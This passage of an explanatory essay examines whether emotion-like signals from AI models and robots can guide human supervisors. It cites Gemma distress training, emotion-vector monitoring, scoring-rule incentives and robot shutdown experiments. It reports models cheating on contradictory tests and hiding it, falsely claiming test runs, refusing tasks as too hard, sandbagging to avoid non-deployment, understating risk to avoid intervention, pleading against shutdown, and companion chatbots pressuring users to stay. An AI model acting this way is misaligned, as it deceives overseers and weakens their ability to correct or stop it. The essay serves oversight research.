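Reassuring Gemma in every message and telling it to stay calm helped, but 10.5% of its responses to the puzzles still showed strong distress. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. Each of the 280 pairs contained a preferred calm answer and a frustrated answer to the same kind of impossible puzzle. After one pass through the pairs, the average rate of strong distress across all the tests fell from 35% to 0.3%. Distress also fell on factual questions and ordinary requests, and Gemma did no worse on tests of mathematics, science and emotional understanding.

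One of the preferred "calm" answers, which the scoring model rated 0, still includes the words "I feel terrible". The training prevented Gemma from falling into distress but did not teach it to recover. When the researchers started the retrained model partway through an extremely distressed response, 38% of its continuations still showed strong distress.

Soligo and colleagues tested whether the training had changed only the model's wording. They identified about 1,200 emotion words in Gemma's vocabulary and measured how strongly the activity in its layers favoured those words, compared with normal conversation. When both models processed the same highly frustrated conversations, the measure for negative emotions peaked at about 1.5 standard deviations above normal in the original model and about 0.5 in the retrained one. A change in wording alone should not have needed the middle layers.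 But retraining only the later layers had little effect, while retraining a few in the middle worked almost as well as retraining all of them.

This is good evidence that the training reduced something internal, at least in Gemma. The measure still relies on emotion words, so it could miss a state that doesn't favour any of them. The researchers acknowledge that there is no independent check for hidden emotions. They would rather prevent the instability in the original training than correct it afterwards.

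### Comparing words with internal readings

Distress in a model's text is useful as a warning because anyone can read it, even without access to the model's internals. But the text does not match readings of those internals closely enough for one to replace the other. Researchers asked Mythos Preview 450 questions, had another model judge the emotion in its answers, and compared those judgments with the internal readings. The correlations ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for whether the emotion was positive or negative, which means the two measures share between 3% and 21% of their variation.

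When the internal reading and the judge's rating of the text disagree, the internal reading is not always more accurate. In one answer, the model described "something that functions like resistance" in a detached tone. The judge found little negative emotion, but the reading for depression was two standard deviations above its average. The model may have been in a negative state that the text did not express, or the vector may have been responding to what the sentence was about, as it would to a sad character in a story.

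Readings taken from inside a model can also shift with context, including the way someone questions it. *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare*, a commentary on Anthropic's tests of the later Claude Mythos 5, reports that the model's readings showed more joy and less fear when an interviewer claimed to come from the company's model welfare team.

Internal readings can rise before a model's text turns emotional. In Gemma, readings of negative emotions were high 20 to 40 tokens before the first emotional words. A model writes that much text in about a second, so an automatic check could pause it in time, but a person couldn't. A supervisor has more time when desperation builds slowly over a long task. In one session, Mythos Preview had to answer a simple question with a tool that returned no output. It tried 847 times, and the "desperate" reading rose gradually.

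A supervisor could have noticed this without an emotion vector. A counter that reported a dozen failed commands in a row would have alerted them much earlier, and the model's own code included the comment "This is getting desperate". An internal reading is worth adding only if it catches problems that simpler signals miss, as it might have done with the calm cheating in Sonnet 4.5. To test whether it does, researchers would have to compare internal readings, text and simple counts on the same unsteered tasks, and see which best identifies the harmful runs early enough to stop them.

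### Emotion monitoring in use

Anthropic suggests that a spike in desperation or panic could trigger closer checks of a model's output. It argues that this might work better than monitoring for a list of specific bad behaviours, because desperation can arise in many situations. The company has tried something similar on samples of Mythos Preview's training sessions. It flagged sessions whose activity for a concept such as distress, deception or unsafe behaviour was high enough to fall in the top 1% of a reference set. Another AI system grouped the flagged sessions and discarded those in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

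In one flagged session, the model had to delete some files but lacked the tool to do it, so it emptied them instead. Activity for guilt and shame rose as it planned this. The alarm led reviewers to the missing tool, which was a fault in the task. Anthropic reports that signs of negative emotion sometimes helped it find and fix badly designed training tasks. This use of a fear-like signal is modest but practical, because reviewers have time to investigate and a false alarm takes them only a few minutes to check.

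For models in everyday use, Anthropic has mainly monitored text. AI systems graded the emotion that Mythos Preview expressed and found it negative in 1–2% of cases, almost always because the model was failing at a task. Several Anthropic employees also reported that the model had declared a task too difficult and refused to continue, which the monitors missed. A monitor for emotional language can easily miss a polite refusal that is obvious to the person waiting for the work.

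Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes the model's expressed emotion in training, use and testing as neutral to mildly positive. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers about 20,000 graded conversations from each of two products. In Claude Code, 0.7% of sessions showed negative emotion, all because of failed tasks. During training, responses in which the model repeatedly changed its answer were three to five times as likely to express distress as other responses. Only about 1% of the distress came from broken or impossible tasks, and the rest came from tasks that were hard to do or verify. Distress may therefore be a reasonable sign that someone should check the answer, though it rarely means the task is impossible.

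The September card uses a different method, which turns the model's internal activity into short descriptions in ordinary language. In one session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote two strategies for a computer game and reported that the second had won "decisively" in its test runs, although it had no way to run code. The description of its internal activity at that point said that it "never actually ran it in the session".

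A description like this is more useful to a supervisor than a gauge that shows only fear, because it identifies what to check. But Anthropic warned in the Mythos Preview card that an earlier version of the technique could invent details, so a supervisor would have to confirm the description before acting on it. Here the supervisor could have done that easily by looking at the session's record, which contained no test runs.

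## Could the signal be gamed?

A supervisor who believed Mythos 5.1's report of its test runs would have accepted a strategy that nobody had tested. When a signal changes what people do, its sender has a reason to shape it, whether the signal is a warning or a boast. The pressure to shape a machine's signals may come from a company that designs the display or from training that rewards some reports more than others.

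The signal could be gamed without anyone intending to deceive. *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* gives three criteria for "functional deception": the signal belongs to the sender's normal repertoire, the sender gives it out of context, where the receiver is likely to misread it, and the receiver's usual response benefits the sender. A robot or a language model could meet all three without having any beliefs about its supervisor.

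### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing to send it and isn't bound by it. Cheap talk works well between people who want the same outcome, such as two people carrying a piano downstairs, who have no reason to lie to each other about the next step. It stops working when the sender and receiver have different interests. If a delivery robot scores better whenever a human helps it, it will learn in training to call for help on every trip, and the supervisor won't be able to tell from a call whether it needs help.

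A penalty for calling can make the calls informative again. In the theory of costly signals, which the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 and Alan Grafen later put into mathematical form, a signal stays reliable if sending it is worthwhile only for those telling the truth. If help is worth 8 points to a stuck robot and 2 points to one that isn't stuck, a 5-point penalty means only the stuck robots will call. With a 1-point penalty they all will, and with a 9-point penalty none will. The penalty has to fall between the two values of help, and a designer may not know either of them.

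### The fork-tailed drongo

The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, uses false alarms to steal food. It follows pied babblers and meerkats as they forage, and when it sees a predator, it gives a true alarm call that sends them running for cover. When one of them finds a large piece of food, the drongo may call with no predator in sight and steal what the frightened animal leaves behind. In *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014) report that theft provides 23% of the drongos' food by weight.

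The victims put up with this because the true alarms are valuable. Animals with a drongo on watch spend less time looking out for predators and find more food. They also risk less by responding to a false alarm, which may lose them a meal, than by ignoring a true one, which may get them killed.

Victims usually stop responding to this kind of deception once false calls become too common. Drongos avoid this by changing their calls. Each bird has between 9 and 32 alarm calls, and of the 51 types that researchers have recorded in false alarms, 45 imitate other species. Flower and colleagues played three alarms, 20 minutes apart, to 22 babblers that had just received food. The babblers went back to eating sooner after the third alarm if all three were the same type, but stayed alert for as long as before if the third was different.

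In 151 repeated attempts to rob the same target, wild drongos changed their call about three-quarters of the time, and were more likely to do so if the last attempt had failed. Changing the call after a failure made the next theft more likely to succeed, although this finding comes from only 60 attempts.

People who have learned to discount one kind of warning may respond again when the wording, sound or colour changes, even if the source is just as unreliable. If developers trained an agent on whether people responded to its warnings, it could learn to vary them, as drongos vary their false alarm calls. As a defence, Flower and colleagues suggest judging the sender by its record across all its signals.

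Siberian jays seem to trust some callers more than others. Neighbouring jays sometimes intrude and give false predator warnings to get at food. In playback experiments, Cunha and Griesser (2021, *Who do you trust?*) found that breeding birds fled sooner and stayed away longer when a warning came from a former group member than from a neighbour or a stranger. A supervisor could likewise log how often each agent's warnings prove justified, whatever form they take, and trust that agent accordingly.

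### Expressions that win cooperation

A display can also influence people without raising a false alarm. In *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation*, De Melo and Terada (2020) had 321 people play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a computer script with a virtual face. In each round, the players got 5 points each if both cooperated and 3 each if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got 2 points and the other got 7.

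Some participants played against a generous script, which always cooperated after they cooperated and sometimes cooperated even after they betrayed it. Others played against an extortionate script, which often betrayed them even after both had cooperated. The face they saw was either cooperative, showing joy when both players cooperated and regret when the script exploited the participant, or competitive, showing regret when both cooperated and joy when the script exploited the participant.

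People cooperated about 10 percentage points more when the face was cooperative, and about 31 points more when the script was generous rather than extortionate. When De Melo and Terada analysed the two scripts separately, the face made a difference only with the generous one. Participants also found the extortionate script's friendly expressions less genuine. The standard test of whether the face's effect differed between the scripts was borderline, but a more targeted test found a difference.

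People may discount an expression when the player's behaviour contradicts it, which is encouraging. But players can recognise an extortionist within a few rounds, while a supervisor often can't see whether an agent has done its job well. De Melo and Terada also told participants that they were playing against other people, so a face might have less effect when people know it belongs to a machine.

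In the U.S. Army's *Future autonomous machines may build trust through emotion* (2020), de Melo suggests that the right combination of actions and emotional displays could "maximize cooperation from Soldiers". A designer with that goal would choose the display that gets the most cooperation, which may not be the one that best informs soldiers about the machine.

### What a warning costs the agent

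Training can distort a warning by putting a price on it. Suppose a failure that the agent didn't flag costs it 10 points, and each flag costs k points whether or not the task then fails. If the risk of failure is p, staying silent costs 10p on average and flagging costs k. It therefore pays to flag only when:

p > k ÷ 10

Raising k from 1 to 5 moves the threshold from 10% to 50% with no change in the danger. The effect on a supervisor can be large. Imagine 1,000 tasks, of which 600 have a 5% risk of failure, 300 have a 20% risk and 100 have a 60% risk, so that about 150 will fail:

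| Cost of a flag (k) | Agent flags when the risk exceeds | Tasks flagged | Failures without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 10% | 400 | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 100 | 90 |
| 7 | 70% | 0 | 150 |

The agent's estimate of the risk could be perfectly calibrated in every row. The calculation resembles the user's escalation rule, but it uses whatever penalties training happens to impose instead of the user's own losses. Developers may never choose k deliberately, but training still penalizes flags if users give lower ratings to agents that interrupt them, or if a benchmark counts a question as a failed task. A supervisor who doesn't know the size of that penalty can't tell whether silence means a risk below 10% or below 50%.

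If raising a flag carries no penalty, the agent flags everything, and the supervisor learns nothing from the flags. The problem is even worse if a flag also excuses failure. Training will then favour giving up on hard tasks, because an agent that attempts one risks a penalty it could avoid by flagging the task and giving up.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) shows how often agents stay silent about a problem they have noticed. Ozer and Nti gave seven models 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. They told the agent to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that its work would be accepted only if it passed every test. They counted it as cheating if the agent edited the tests or changed its program to pass the contradictory one.

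| Model | Runs with cheating | Cheating runs in which it clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 240 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 of 120 | 23 of 78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 of 120 | 30 of 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 of 120 | 70 of 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 of 120 | 19 of 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

The two Claude models told the user about the faulty test in 238 of their 240 runs. For the other five models, two AI judges agreed that the model's reasoning had recognised the conflict in 97% of the cheating runs. But most of these models left the problem out of the report or described it only vaguely. In about a third of the cheating runs, the reasoning also considered whether a grader or reviewer would notice.

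Ozer and Nti then added a short instruction telling the agent to leave a test failing if it contradicted the specification, and to explain the conflict. They added that reporting the conflict was "an acceptable outcome". None of the seven models cheated in 280 runs. The new wording removed the disadvantage of reporting, but it also told the agent which instruction took priority, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Some of the original "cheating" may have been a reasonable guess at what contradictory instructions meant, although that doesn't excuse hiding the guess from the user.

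### Rewarding honest probabilities

Developers can avoid putting a price on flags by asking the agent for a probability and scoring it against what happens. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. The best-known one uses squared error. If the true risk of failure is p, the agent reports q, and a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, then:

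expected squared error = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The report affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when q equals p. If the true risk is 30%, an honest report has an expected error of 0.21. Reporting 10% or 50% raises it to 0.25, and reporting zero raises it to 0.30.

But an agent can also reduce the second term by making the outcome certain. If it answers a question wrongly on purpose and says it has no chance of being right, its squared error is zero. Small language models learn to do this, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. When they rewarded a model only for the accuracy of its stated confidence, it got almost every question wrong. By the end of training with such rewards, a model might answer "Unknown" with a confidence of zero.

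The remedy is to reward correct answers too. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model gets a point for a correct answer and, whether right or wrong, loses the squared error of its confidence. If it has a chance p of being right and reports that chance honestly, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises as the model gets better and is never negative. Giving up scores zero, so the model can't expect to do worse by trying. But if developers count the squared error twice, the expected reward becomes p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. The model then does better by skipping any question it would probably get wrong.

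Tan and colleagues tested these rewards on questions about a set of source texts, some of which they had removed to make the questions harder:

| Reward | Easy questions right | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correct answers, minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correct answers, minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
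| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones, as it would if the model were avoiding hard work. On one set of mathematics problems, though, the doubled penalty did almost no harm, while on another the model gave up on nearly everything. These were small models answering questions, but the same calculation applies to any agent that can choose to fail.

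Even a well-designed scoring rule helps little with rare dangers. An agent that reports a 1-in-1,000 risk as zero adds only one millionth to its expected squared error. A logarithmic score is much harsher, because the penalty for reporting zero is unlimited if the failure happens. But the agent can learn from that penalty only if the failure happens during training, and a 1-in-1,000 failure will occur only about ten times in 10,000 runs.

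The score also depends on someone checking the outcome. If 30% of tasks fail but the grader notices only half of the failures, the agent gets its best expected score by reporting a 15% chance of failure, so it learns to predict the chance that a failure will be noticed. If people check only the tasks it flags, the failures it doesn't flag never affect its score.

Proper scoring rules also assume that a forecast can't change the event it predicts, an assumption that *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces to a 1956 paper. But a warning is supposed to change the event. Suppose an agent faces a 65% risk of failure, and its supervisor steps in at any report of 60% or more, which cuts the risk to 2%. If the agent honestly reports 65%, the supervisor steps in, the failure probably doesn't happen, and the expected squared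 error is 0.42. If it reports 59%, nobody steps in and the expected error is only 0.23, so the agent gets a better score by understating the risk and keeping its supervisor from helping.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that when forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring report generally differs from what the forecaster believes. If the forecast has only limited influence on a yes-or-no outcome, they can design rules that bring the best-scoring report as close to accurate as they like. This is impossible with more than two outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), Chan adds audits to a similar model and finds that strictly proper rules still don't deter manipulation, but a simple class of other rules does. Developers could instead ask the machine to estimate the risk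 if nobody steps in, but when a warning led someone to step in, they would never see what would have happened otherwise.

An agent may also have a direct stake in what the supervisor does next. Suppose training gives it a bonus for finishing without interruption, the true risk is 35%, and the supervisor steps in when the reported risk reaches 30%. Leaving aside any effect on the outcome, reporting 29% instead of 35% adds only 0.0036 to the expected squared error, so even a very small bonus would outweigh the added penalty.

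### Does training hide the state?

Developers can also weaken a signal by training a model to sound calm. Anthropic argues that teaching models to suppress emotional expression may leave the underlying activity in place and teach them to mask it, "a form of learned deception" that could spread to other behaviour. It would rather have systems that visibly express such states. The steered Claude sounded composed while it cheated, which shows that a model's words can fail to match its internal state, but not that training causes the mismatch.

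The best evidence against the argument is that training that almost eliminated Gemma's expressions of distress also reduced internal measures of negative emotion. Soligo and colleagues don't assume that this will hold for other models. They suggest that Gemma's incoherent breakdowns may mean it can't control what it expresses. A more capable model might learn to hide something like anger towards a user and act on it. They particularly warn against training a model to remove emotion from its written reasoning, because supervisors may need that reasoning to spot problems.

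Retraining Gemma may have removed a warning that supervisors need, even if it removed the distress itself and not just its expression. The model still can't solve impossible puzzles, and its distress may have been partly a response to being stuck. Developers who train a model to be calmer should therefore also check that it still tells the user when it can't do a task.

### Training models to own up

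Another approach is to reward a model for admitting what it did wrong. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession for honesty alone, and nothing in it affects the reward for the main answer. In the earlier example, this would mean that the machine loses no reward for raising a flag but is still penalised for a false one.

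Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, not just those in which the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved in 22% of cases, for instance, it failed to confess in a fifth of those.

OpenAI also tested confessions with a judge that was easy to fool. The model had to write sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of the wrong length, which fooled the judge more and more often. The same judge scored the confessions, but they still became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

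*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the method to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers collect a reward for turning themselves in and keep the proceeds of the crime. The paper argues that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn that reward. A model might have a 10% chance of solving a hard problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so training favours tricking it. But once the model has cheated, it can easily show how it did so. If the judge accepts an honest admission more than half the time, and a false denial only half the time, admitting the cheating earns more reward on average.

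This argument is strongest for deliberate shortcuts. Most of the missed confessions happened when the model was confused or hadn't noticed its mistake, and a supervisor needs some other warning in those cases. A false "nothing to report" can also be as hard to check as the original work, so a model that could predict which lies would succeed might have less reason to be honest.

A newer version of the training made the model more likely to admit bad behaviour in most tests. It made the model less likely to do so in one test, where the model had a reason to underperform on purpose because a high score would stop its developers from deploying it. Barak and colleagues found that in most of the missed cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why. They also note that a model may answer honestly about the rules it is asked to check without mentioning a problem nobody thought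 to ask about.

Confessions come after the answer, too late to stop a machine from deleting a file. They may also lose their protection from penalties once the machine is in use. A supervisor who reads a confession will probably reject the work, and if those rejections feed into later training, the machine will again be penalized for confessing.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a related method in which researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and the models then also admitted to hidden objectives in tests designed to conceal them. Split personality training puts honest reporting in a small set of extra weights that stays switched off while the model does its main work. Training those weights therefore can't change how the model does that work, whereas confession training adjusts the same weights that produce the main answer.

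In October 2026, Ozer and Nti found low rates of disclosure in the agents' ordinary reports. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's results, which concern confessions. But most users read the ordinary reports, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reports clearly explained the conflict in fewer than one in five of its cheating runs.

### False warnings from outside

Outsiders can also exploit a signal by setting it off when nothing is wrong, perhaps to stop the machine or distract the supervisor. Suppose a supervisor can check 50 warnings a day and normally gets 40, of which 10 are real. If an outsider triggers another 160 that look the same, a supervisor who checks 50 at random will catch, on average, only two or three of the 10 real ones. If this continues for weeks, alarm fatigue will make the supervisor miss even more.

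Like the jays, the supervisor can consider where a warning comes from. If the 160 extra warnings share a source, such as one customer's messages, limiting that source to ten checks a day leaves time for the other 40. An outsider who can use many sources will get around this limit, so the supervisor should also investigate any sudden rise in warnings. A signal that reacts to alarming language in a message is easier for an outsider to set off than one based on the agent's own failed actions.

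Raising the threshold until the false warnings stop would also block some real ones, which may be what the outsider wanted. A safer response is to have the machine pause automatically before any action it can't undo, so that preventing the most serious mistakes doesn't depend on a supervisor finding the right warning among 200.

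## Does apparent distress distort the supervisor's judgement?

An automatic pause before an irreversible action helps only if the supervisor is willing to stop the machine. If the machine seems frightened or upset, the supervisor may focus on its apparent feelings instead of the hazard, and hesitate to stop, overrule or replace it.

Suppose a failure would do 100 units of harm and stopping the machine costs 10 units of lost work. The supervisor should stop it whenever the risk of failure is above 10%. If stopping it also feels cruel, and the supervisor gives that feeling the weight of another 15 units, the threshold rises to 25%:

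stop when risk of failure > (cost of stopping + weight given to the distress) ÷ harm from a failure

Machines with a risk between 10% and 25% then keep running, although their distress gave the supervisor no information about the risk. Whether the extra weight is a mistake depends partly on whether the machine has anything to lose, which is disputed. But experiments with robots show that people do give weight to apparent distress.

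### Switching off a robot that objects

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching...* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, the same model of small humanoid robot that crouched in Moshkina's evacuation experiment. They planned a week's activities with it and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A voice from a loudspeaker then said they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot responded "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared.

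Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 who did not hear it. Most of those who left it on said they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. People who switched it off despite the plea took 10.0 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 seconds when the robot was silent. A delivery robot moving at walking pace would travel about seven metres in the extra five seconds.

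The plea delayed people most when the robot had been businesslike beforehand. The robot had joked and talked about its birthday with half of the participants, and had only recorded the answers of the other half. After the plea, people took 6.2 seconds to switch off the chatty robot and 14.4 seconds to switch off the businesslike one. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that an emotional outburst was harder to make sense of from a robot that had shown no emotion before. The times in the businesslike group varied widely, so a few very slow people may account for much of the difference. Still, the result does not support the idea that a machine can safely plead if it is otherwise impersonal.

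Leaving the robot on was hardly an error in this experiment, because switching it off was optional and nothing bad would happen if it stayed on. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) instead instructed 106 students in advance to turn Nao off at the end of a task. As the students were about to do so, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." A third (35) left it on, although this count may include some who told the experimenter that they didn't know what to do. Every student heard the plea, so the experiment has no comparison group. In Horstmann and colleagues' study, however, almost everyone switched off a robot that made no plea, even though they were free to leave it on, so the plea probably explains most of the refusals.

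Some of the students were in charge of the robot and approved or forbade each of its moves across a grid of tiles. In a second group, the student and the robot guided each other, and a third group only talked to it. Being in charge made no significant difference to how many people gave in to the robot's plea to be left on, but those in charge were quicker to refuse and slower to accept. People who felt more tension after the plea were more likely to leave the robot on. Authority may therefore make supervisors quicker to refuse without making them more likely to do so.

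Information may help more than authority. When students were undecided, the experimenter assured them that turning the robot off would not harm it, and they then turned it off. This is weak evidence, because people in a laboratory tend to trust the experimenter. Still, a supervisor who knows in advance that a machine will restart with its memory intact has less reason to hesitate.

People can also hesitate when a machine makes no plea. Őrsi and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by Bartneck and others, who told participants that switching off a robot would erase its memories and personality. Everyone switched it off, but they hesitated almost three times as long when the robot had been intelligent and agreeable during a game.

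The way an industrial robotic arm shuts down can affect whether people describe it as dying. In an experiment for *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students sorted screws for about two minutes while a robotic arm leaned over the table as though it was interested in their work. They then pressed a button to turn it off. For half of them, all the motors cut out at once, as they do in most robots, and most of these students described the arm as having died. For the others, the arm slowly folded in on itself before the power went off, and most said it had gone to sleep.

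A designer could use the slower movement for routine shutdowns, but an emergency stop can't wait for the arm to fold up. The slower movement also made the arm seem more likeable, intelligent and alive. In Bartneck's experiment, people were slower to switch off a robot that seemed intelligent and agreeable, so the slower movement might make people hesitate longer before the next shutdown. Oberlender and Erel tested only one shutdown per person and did not measure hesitation.

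### Overruling a robot that cries

A supervisor also has to be able to give orders that the machine seems to dislike. In *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2012), 20 students at Tufts University used spoken commands to make a Nao robot knock down towers of aluminium cans. The researchers told them that they had to topple at least one of the three towers and that more would be better. The robot had just finished building the red tower in front of them and said it was very proud of it.

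The robot obeyed every order from ten of the students, but protested when the other ten told it to knock down the red tower. It first objected that it had just built the tower, then that it had worked really hard on it. At the third order it said "Please, no!", knelt with its head in its hand and made sobbing noises. At the fourth it walked slowly to the tower and knocked it down.

Four of the ten students who heard the robot protest left the red tower standing, while all ten who heard no protest had the robot knock it down. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven in the expected direction about 4% of the time, or in either direction about 9% of the time. In a second experiment, the robot was set to protest to all 13 students, and eight spared the tower, though one of them never ordered the robot to topple it and so never heard the protest. Across the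 two experiments, 11 of the 22 people who heard the protest spared the tower.

The protest made people uncomfortable, but it is not clear that their discomfort affected what they did. In the first experiment, people rated their comfort with ordering the robot to destroy the red tower on a nine-point scale. Those who met the protest averaged 5.0, and those who did not averaged 8.5. Yet among people who met the protest, those who gave way were not significantly less comfortable than those who insisted. They differed more in their beliefs about the robot. In the second experiment, people who thought someone was controlling it remotely were more likely to insist. An experimenter in another room was in fact operating it.

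Briggs and Scheutz regard protest as a potential safety feature. They imagine a robot that recognises an unethical order and tries to talk its operator out of it, which could prevent serious harm. But half of the students gave way when the robot protested over a stack of empty cans. If a protest works just as well for a trivial reason, it does little to help the supervisor recognise a serious one.

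The effect does not seem to depend on a human-like body or voice. Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, found no significant difference between protests from a small humanoid and from a robot with no human features. Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz (2015), in *When Robots Object*, compared speech with text on a laptop screen, where a sad emoticon replaced the sobs. Of the 21 students in each group, 8 spared the tower after a spoken protest and 11 after a written one, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper concludes that speech probably makes people slightly more hesitant, even though fewer students spared the tower after hearing it.

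This is relevant to AI agents because they mostly communicate in text. The comparison is imperfect because Nao also knelt in front of the students who read its protest. But when the 11 students in the written group who spared the tower explained why, ten mentioned the robot's reluctance and only one mentioned its crying posture. A written objection with a reason may be persuasive without any display of emotion.

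### Turning down a robot for a job

Sympathy can also affect how people judge a machine's work. In *Believing in BERT* (Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues, 2016), 21 people aged 22 to 72 made a pretend omelette with three versions of a humanoid kitchen robot, then chose one for the job. Version A was silent and handed over its polystyrene eggs without dropping any. Version B was also silent, but it dropped an egg and then tried another way of handing it over. Version C, which could speak, also dropped an egg, then apologised with an exaggerated look of sadness and said it would try something different.

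Fifteen people chose the talkative version, even though working with it took about 50% longer. Six chose the reliable one, and nobody chose the silent one that dropped an egg. Sympathy was probably not the main reason for preferring the talkative version, because those who did mostly mentioned communication such as its asking whether they were ready for each egg. One said it had stopped them wondering what would happen next. Their preference is therefore partly evidence for transparency, and the experiment did not separate the effect of transparency from that of emotion.

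The clearer evidence of distorted judgement comes from the end of the task, when version C asked whether it had done well and whether it had got the job. It understood only "yes" and "no", and at least nine people seemed unsure how to answer. One woman tried "maybe", then said "yes", but afterwards chose the reliable robot on her questionnaire. Another participant wrote "emotional blackmail" on his notepad and underlined the second word. A third felt bad about saying no because the robot's face had looked so sad, but the researchers had not programmed it to react to his answer.

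Only one person clearly gave the robot a false answer, and she corrected it on paper a few minutes later. But a company that collected ratings through the robot's question would have recorded her as satisfied. Developers who train AI agents on users' approval face the same risk if an agent seems to care about the result. They could avoid it by asking for ratings elsewhere, after the user has finished talking to the agent.

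### A face does not reliably win help

Apparent emotion might be worth some distortion if it made people much more willing to help a machine in difficulty. Morales, Carter and colleagues (2019), in *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots*, tested this with Baxter, a large industrial robot that packed groceries for 64 people. Half saw a face on its screen that was happy while the robot worked well, and turned surprised and then sad when it could not pick up a cereal box. The other half saw a blank screen. Of the 32 people who saw the face, 24 helped with the box, compared with 21 of the 32 who saw the blank screen, which is not a significant difference.

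The robot's earlier behaviour seems to have mattered more. It was programmed to knock over or crush some of the shopping, and to throw a foam potato past the person or wave a box close to them. Of the people who had not yet seen any of this, 81% helped with the cereal box, compared with 59% of those who had. It is sensible to stay out of reach of a robot that has just thrown something past you, even if it looks sad.

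The face also misled some participants into thinking that the robot was angry with them, because it turned red and angry during the dangerous movements. One participant judged that the early failure was an accident because the robot looked sad, but that a later failure was no accident because the robot looked angry. When Morales and colleagues asked all 64 participants how a robot should show that something was wrong, 29 suggested a spoken or other audio message and 14 suggested facial expressions.

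### Warnings about the task and pleas for the machine

A display can be about the task ("this may fail") or about the machine itself ("do not turn me off"). The subject of the sentence is not always a good guide to which kind it is, because a supervisor sometimes needs to know about the machine's own condition. A better test is whether the message would still matter if the machine felt nothing:

| Message | Would it matter if the machine felt nothing? |
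|---|---|
| "This load may slip when I lift it" | Yes, it warns of a risk to the task |
| "My battery will run out in two minutes" | Yes, the work will stop |
| "If you cut the power now, the arm will drop the load" | Yes, it affects how to stop the machine safely |
| "I had only just built that tower" | Partly, since the order would destroy some work |
| "Please don't turn me off, I'm afraid of the dark" | No |

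The evidence is clearest against pleas like the last one. They contained no information about any danger, yet they led about a third of people to leave a robot running, once even against an explicit instruction. The red tower is a mixed case because the robot gave a reason before it began to sob. The students' explanations suggest that the reason and the repeated refusals may have had more influence than the sobbing.

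None of these experiments shows that a plea causes accidents, because no hazard grew worse while people hesitated. A participant who would spare a toy robot in a quiet laboratory might switch it off at once if it were rolling towards a child. The studies also did not compare a plea with a task warning of similar length and urgency. To find out whether apparent distress hides a hazard, researchers would have to let the danger rise visibly while the robot pleads, and measure how much later people stop it than they stop a silent one.

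This evidence supports plain warnings about the task, but emotional warnings are harder to classify. The kitchen robot expressed sadness about a dropped egg, yet this led people to expect that rejecting the robot would hurt it. Baxter showed an angry face during a dangerous movement, and people read the anger as an attitude towards them. A frightened voice that makes people leave a building faster could have the same side effect and make them slower to switch off the robot that warned them. Text such as "80% chance of dropping the load" carries less of this risk.

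### Chatbots that make it hard to leave

Companies that sell AI companions have a commercial reason to use the second kind of display. A user who says goodbye is, in effect, switching the chatbot off for the day. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested what happens when the chatbot resists. Participants talked to a companion for 15 minutes, learned they had completed the required time, and sent a farewell. The companion sent one of six randomly assigned replies, and participants could keep talking for up to ten more minutes. One reply was neutral. The other five pressured the user to stay, for example by complaining that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something the user would miss, or pleading "Please don't leave, I need you!"

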